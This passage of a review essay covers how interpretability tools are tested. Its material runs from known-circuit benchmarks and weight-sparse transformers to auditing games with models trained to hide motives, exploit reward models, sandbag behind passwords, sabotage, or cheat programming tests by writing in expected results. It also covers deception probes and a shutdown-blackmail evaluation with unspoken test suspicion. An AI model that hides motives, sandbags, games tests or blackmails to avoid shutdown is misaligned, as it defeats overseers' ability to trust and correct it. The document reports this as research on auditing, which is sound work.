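| Carried one, Gemma-2 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

"Neurons" here are the individual, untransformed numbers in an activation. The supervised method, distributed alignment search, is trained to find new directions that make the swaps succeed. Across the 16 combinations of variable and model that include autoencoders, it scored an average of 7 percentage points higher than neurons. Autoencoder features scored an average of 7 points lower than neurons, and they scored lower in all 16 combinations. When only the best layer for each method is counted, autoencoder features scored higher than neurons in three combinations, each time by one point.

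The way features were selected can't explain this result, because Mueller and colleagues used the same supervised procedure to choose among neurons, principal components and autoencoder features. But the comparison covers only known concepts. Autoencoders are meant for cases where researchers don't yet know which variable to look for, and in those cases they can't use distributed alignment search.

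The true mechanism isn't known in this track either. When no method finds the carried one in Gemma-2, the tools may have failed, or the model may add numbers in some other way. High scores are ambiguous too. Arad and colleagues report that adding non-linear functions to the supervised method raised its score on city attributes in Llama by 8 to 12 points. They warn that such a flexible method may learn the variable on its own instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues had shown for untrained networks.

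### What predicted a correct answer

Scoring connections instead of whole components made the largest difference on the known circuit. For the single-step gradient estimate, AUROC rose from 0.30 to 0.73. With several steps, it rose from 0.62 to 0.71 or 0.81, depending on the version. The same pattern appears in CMD on the language models, but partly because the evaluation counts a component as all of its outgoing connections.

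The evidence for using several gradient steps instead of one is less consistent. Gupta and colleagues found that it made a poor method statistically indistinguishable from ACDC on their 16 models. On the benchmark's known circuit, one version raised the AUROC by 0.08 and the other lowered it by 0.02. Random scores had an AUROC of 0.44 on that circuit instead of the expected 0.5 or so, so differences of a few hundredths are probably noise.

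The choice of ablation seems to matter much more in the language models than on the known circuit. In GPT-2, the gradient estimate gets a better CMD with values from another input (0.03) than with averages (0.29). On the known circuit, averages do marginally better, at 0.78 against 0.73. Mueller and colleagues expected values from another input to do better in the language models, because the faithfulness test uses the same kind of replacement. A researcher who saw only the CMD scores could have mistaken this match between the tool and the test for greater accuracy.

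Too few examples can make a tool fail. The clearest evidence comes from principal components. The colour task has 110 training examples, and the easier science questions have 2,251. When the variable was the answer itself, principal components scored below neurons on the colour task by 27 points in Gemma-2 and 21 points in Llama, but on the science questions by only 4 points and 1 point. A shortage of examples may also explain why exact patching got an AUROC of only 0.28, because it needs a separate run for every connection and Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. The low score could also be because exact patching tests one connection at a time and can miss connections that matter only together. The published comparison doesn't separate these two causes.

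The variety of examples also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study in which circuits did poorly on inputs chosen to break them. That result doesn't show how much a more varied set of examples would improve a tool's AUROC on a known circuit. Measuring this would be useful and require fairly few resources.

The task affected faithfulness scores more than the size of the model did. In Llama, the several-step method along inputs scored 0.01 on the indirect-object task, 0.14 on colour questions and 0.22 on the hard science questions. On the indirect-object task it scored between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four language models, although the largest has about 70 times as many parameters as the smallest. Nobody has measured how size affects the share of correct connections, because no model of Llama's size has a fully known circuit.

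Tools also seem to do better when few components implement the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found signs that circuits are harder to recover from their trained networks than from the compiled ones, where each variable has its own direction.

### How far the rankings carry over

The main objection to all these tests is that planted mechanisms are cleaner than learned ones. An InterpBench model performs one small task, while a language model performs thousands with the same components. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their models set a useful minimum standard, because a tool that fails on them won't give faithful results on the largest models.

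InterpBench provides some evidence that its models resemble ordinary ones of the same size. The researchers trained ordinary networks on 11 of the tasks, ran ACDC at different thresholds and removed whatever it rejected. The resulting accuracies correlated more strongly with those of the InterpBench models than with those of the compiled models. The InterpBench models' weight distribution was also much closer to that of the ordinary networks. All of these networks were tiny, though, and the comparison doesn't cover the difference between models trained on one task and models trained on many.

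A method could also fail the minimum standard on InterpBench because of how the models were trained, and still work on a language model. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores, and suggest that this is why gradient methods did badly.

The table compares the rankings directly, using the scores that Mueller and colleagues published. It gives the rank correlation between columns for the ten methods other than random scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

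| Rankings compared | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit and GPT-2 | 0.0 | 0.35 |
| Known circuit and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Exact patching distorts the comparison because it ranked first on GPT-2 and last on the known circuit. Without it, the methods rank in nearly the same order on the two language models, but that order agrees only moderately with the ranking on the known circuit. These figures are rough because they come from nine or ten methods and a single known circuit. The columns also use different measures, so the disagreement may come from the difference between correctness and faithfulness instead of that between planted and learned mechanisms. Computing CMD on the model with the known circuit would help to separate these two explanations.

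Other work suggests that the measure is at least part of the problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) collected 1,680 outputs from four discovery methods on 14 tasks and checked whether the circuit with the best faithfulness score also behaved best on held-out prompts. Sometimes it didn't, even among circuits of the same size from the same method. The reference circuits weren't always good either. On a task about Python documentation, the reference circuit was correct on 34% of held-out prompts, and several methods found circuits that did better. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, reports several scores separately because its developers found that measures of how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, how much it overlaps with other circuits and how useful it is in applications can disagree.

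### Models trained with sparse weights

Developers can also train a model in a way that encourages it to learn a simple mechanism, instead of planting one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to very few places.

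They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a given level of performance when they replaced everything else with its average. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces one signal that flags the opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

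Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the signal and stray brackets in a comment should raise it. Both caused errors in the full sparse model, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. As with the extra sentences about Mary and John, the explanation predicted errors that the researchers hadn't used to find it.

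These results show that the same pruning method returns smaller and more readable circuits from a sparse model, but they are weaker evidence that the method is more often right. Gao and colleagues picked the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They write that replacement with averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. A direct test would plant the same circuit in a sparse and a dense network and compare a tool's AUROC on the two.

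A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both in training and in use. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

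*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which wasn't true of the dense model Pythia-70m. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) proposes a different architecture to narrow the efficiency gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. They propose copying only a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, because copying everything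 a large model does would take too much compute. The sparse model's circuits would explain only the sparse model, so a developer would still have to show that the original works the same way.

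## Tests on large models with hidden behaviours

No model with tens of billions of parameters has a known circuit to check a tool against. Researchers can still train such a model to have a secret and see whether an auditor discovers it. This tests whether acting on a tool's output leads people to the right conclusion, which is what a developer usually wants from a "reliable" tool. The measure is uplift:

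$$\text{uplift}=\Pr[\text{right conclusion with the tool}]-\Pr[\text{right conclusion without it}].$$

A tool can provide no uplift even if everything it shows is true, because the auditor might have learned the same thing by questioning the model or might misread the tool's output.

### An auditing game with a planted motive

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit faults in reward models, the networks that developers use to score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this training for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model first read synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in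 recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why it did so.

To win, auditors had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour; noticing the chocolate, a symptom of that motive, was not enough. Three of four human teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. People can play such a game only once, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that could play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and look at features from a sparse autoencoder. On its own, it won 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. It won 42% of the time when another program combined the findings of many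 runs. These rates may be too high, because the team had also used the game to develop the agent.

Bricken and colleagues call both the interpretability tools and the search of training data key to winning, but the two are hard to separate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agent could win with an autoencoder trained on the audited model's own data, but failed with one whose data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have been little more than an indirect way to search the training data, and an outside auditor without that data couldn't have built it.

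### Descriptions in plain English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to remove this dependence with a natural language autoencoder. It compresses an activation $h$ into a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description $z$, and a second, the reconstructor $R$, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h-R(z)\|^2\big].$$

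The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The training objective does not require descriptions to be true, and some contained invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, but the team could check this only for claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

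In the auditing game, agents with this tool could find the hidden motive without access to training data. In a typical winning run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of this behaviour as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic data did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, but none for the idea that connected them.

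There are reasons for caution about this result. The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held whatever that model had learned about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. A version of the tool trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. How much the tool helped also depended on the auditor's other resources. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training often found the Oxford paper almost at once, and for them the descriptions were nearly a distraction.

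### Fifty-six models with secrets

Because one planted motive is a narrow basis for ranking tools, Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have each behaviour in four ways. The model learned the behaviour from either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and was then given either weaker or stronger training not to confess.

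An AI agent investigated each of the resulting 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
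| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals because they only change how the auditor prompts it. The helper is another language model that writes many different prompts. Steering towards honesty does use the internals. The researchers computed a direction from pairs of honest and dishonest answers and added it to the model's activations. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

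Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that use a model's internals. Whether the tools helped depended on how the audited model had been trained. The table gives their average effect on the success rate.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training not to confess | Stronger training not to confess |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | about 0 | −3.8 points |

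Each cell covers only 14 models, so a difference of three or four points may not mean much. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 of the models with the weaker training, which could account for part of the gain in the first cell. Even so, the pattern shows no sign that training a model to keep secrets makes its internals more revealing, a possible side effect that UK AISI asks about in its agenda.

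### When the auditor misses the signal

An agent can miss a hidden behaviour even when its tool shows the right evidence, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model wrote expected results into its programs. Agents also neglected good tools. They never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper.

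The agent did sometimes make use of the evidence. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. However, two of the prompting tools with a helper each led to 15 successful runs. This was also one of the models on which the researchers had tuned their tools.

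The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and the uplift measured with it may not hold for other auditors. A more capable auditor might make better use of a tool's evidence, which would raise the tool's uplift, but it might also get further with chat alone, which would reduce the uplift.

### Innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so an auditor is always right to suspect one. Developers also need to know how often a tool flags a harmless model. If one model in 100 is dangerous, a detector that catches it but also flags 10% of the others will raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false.

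Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models in a game about detecting sandbagging, which means concealing one's abilities during a test. A red team prepared two models that did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three harmless models with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, varying prompts and applying probes for deception. It classified one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. After another 80 hours, in which it was also allowed to train the models, it got two right. The first score gives no reason to trust the methods, though it doesn't prove they were worse than guessing, since someone tossing coins would get at most one of five right 19% of the time.

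The probes did better than the blue team's overall result suggests. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, where reading its answers had failed. But the harmless models' odd habits also triggered the probes, and the blue team couldn't tell which readings to believe. The most effective method was training on a single correct answer to a test question, which doesn't involve interpretability. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it.

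An audit at Anthropic went much better, but on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly classified all five within two hours. The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but this got lost in a summary of about 2,100 of them. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most alarming scores. The result supports using such audits against open sabotage, but it doesn't support using interpretability tools in them, because all the evidence was in what the models wrote and did.

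### What a lie detector detects

The false alarms in the sandbagging game illustrate a general problem with deception probes, which learn whatever distinguishes their two sets of training examples. Deception may be only one of the differences. UK AISI asks whether researchers can separate a model's intention to deceive from its representation of what is true. It would also be hard to notice if a detector tracked the user's beliefs instead of the model's.

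Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 statements, and the model and its user believe the same thing about 980 of them. A probe that detects only the user's belief will be right on 98% of new statements of the same kind and wrong on the 2% where the two beliefs differ. Those cases matter most, because a model that flatters a mistaken user has to say something it doesn't believe. The researcher could expose the fault by testing the probe on statements the user is always mistaken about, but she would then have to repeat the test for every other property that might accompany lying, including double negatives.

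UK AISI also asks whether lie detectors carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. A probe is a direction in one network's activations, so a developer has to train a new one for each model, and only the method can carry over. That method needs examples that people can label as lies. When a model gives a wrong answer to a question that no person can answer, nobody can tell whether it lied or made a mistake. A stronger model's honesty would matter most on these questions. UK AISI suggests using detectors while someone interrogates the model about specific statements, or combining several detectors, though probes trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes.

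### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to read from a model's activations, because the subject of narrow training often shows up there even when the prompt gives no reason for it. To find a model's secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for concepts that are active at the start of an answer but appear nowhere in the conversation. Results on planted behaviour can also vary a great deal with how the model was trained; *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) on this point.

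Karvonen and colleagues therefore collected unexpected behaviour that arose without anyone planting it. Their method works as follows:

1. They run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 answers to each.
2. An AI investigator picks out something odd in the answers.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the odd behaviour still occurs.
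4. Each edit becomes a test question: would this change to the prompt change the behaviour? The answer is yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by at most 15.

In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short function that returns a random number in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers was wrong, so the original names had apparently caused the errors.

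The team then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effect of such edits, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of a tool that reads activations. They tried sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, all of which had helped auditors find planted behaviour. None improved its predictions for either Gemma or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another AI model had searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

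The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The natural language autoencoder explicitly described the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor who sees two concepts in the same activations still has to guess whether one produced the other.

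However, Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor intervene on the model, because changing an activation is close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast. The study is therefore not evidence against ablation or patching. It is also unknown how well a perfect tool would have done, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

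### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to use these tools when deciding whether to release a model, and they report some of the results in system cards, which describe the model's testing. According to Karvonen and colleagues, in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic applies interpretability to questions that have no known answer. These include whether a model suspects, without writing it down, that it is being tested, whether it is thinking about how its work will be graded, and whether it has negative emotions it doesn't express. Most of these findings come with warnings about how far to trust them.

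A model's good behaviour in a test can be uninformative if the model suspects it is being tested. In one test, Anthropic checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't, and in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion. However, descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that description is accurate, the test may reveal little about what the model would do in a real office.

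The same team measured how common such suspicion was by taking 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counting a transcript as showing suspicion if the description of any of them referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed suspicion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion in writing. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work at Anthropic, the measure flagged two, both about designing evaluations. Flags became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and mostly less common when they made the prompts more realistic.

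These checks suggest that the measure goes up and down with the model's suspicion, but the percentages themselves mean little. If each description had a one in 1,000 chance of mentioning a test by accident, independently of the others, then

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 5\%$$

of transcripts would be flagged for no reason. With 500 tokens per transcript it would be 39%. The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test it found less than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Describing every token would take about 500 tokens of output each, which is too expensive for long transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

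Some findings from these audits were easier to check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Well before the first Russian word, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Anyone at the company could confirm the fault by reading the data.

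The researchers who confirmed these findings with several other methods all work for Anthropic. The company has released trained natural language autoencoders for open models, so outsiders can test the tool on those. To repeat the analysis of Opus 4.6, they would need Anthropic to give them access to the model's activations. The study by Karvonen and colleagues is the closest to an outside check on the tool, but three of its four authors also work at Anthropic.

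### The dispute over the field's usefulness

Sceptics think these results are too little to show for years of work. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a neural network is a complex system like the weather, which nobody predicts by following individual molecules. A large model's weights fill terabytes. If someone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph, they write, the model could probably have been far smaller. So they expect any summary short enough to understand to leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

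Part of this argument depends on what the explanation is for. We can learn why a model answered in Russian without a paragraph that explains the whole model, and the circuit that closes strings in a sparse model has only 12 nodes. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a search for a small circuit can discard components that rarely matter.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also rely on the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another data set it responded to a different kind. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, which did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, the company reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting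 harmful intent in users' messages. This result agrees with the benchmark on which autoencoder features were worse than untransformed neurons at locating a known variable. In both cases researchers already knew what they were looking for, so neither result shows how well autoencoders reveal something unexpected.

Another criticism is that a behaviour may not have a single mechanism to find. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a smaller Chinchilla model in 2023, the rest of the network typically restored about 70% of the lost output. Bailey and colleagues found in 2024 that networks can produce the same harmful behaviour with many different patterns of activation. If so, a monitor that recognises one pattern may miss the others.

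Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. But AuditBench tested a method of this general kind, steering towards honesty, and it had the lowest success rate in the table. Such steering may work better for changing a model's behaviour than for investigating it. The comparison at least suggests that the sceptics' preferred methods need the same tests of uplift as the ones they criticise.

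Defenders of the tools make a more limited claim, that they help auditors think of hypotheses which other methods can then test, as with the Russian answers. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four such cases from the work on natural language autoencoders and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour alone. This doesn't show that the tool was useless, because guessing a cause after someone has confirmed it is easier than choosing which of many guesses to investigate. Still, an auditor should first ask a language model for hypotheses, which takes little effort, and credit the tool only with what it adds to them.

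The two sides disagree most about the tools' value for questions that no other method can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion caused a model to behave well. Defenders see these questions as the best reason to have the tools. But wrong answers to them would also do the most harm, because nobody could detect the errors. Karvonen and colleagues propose judging tools on similar questions whose answers are known. They found no uplift on their own test questions, which they regard as a bad sign for the harder ones. They don't know whether the activations lack the information about causes or the current tools fail to extract it. Training the tools on thousands of prompt edits with known effects might help them extract it, but if the activations lack the information, auditors will have to trace the model's weights and circuits instead.
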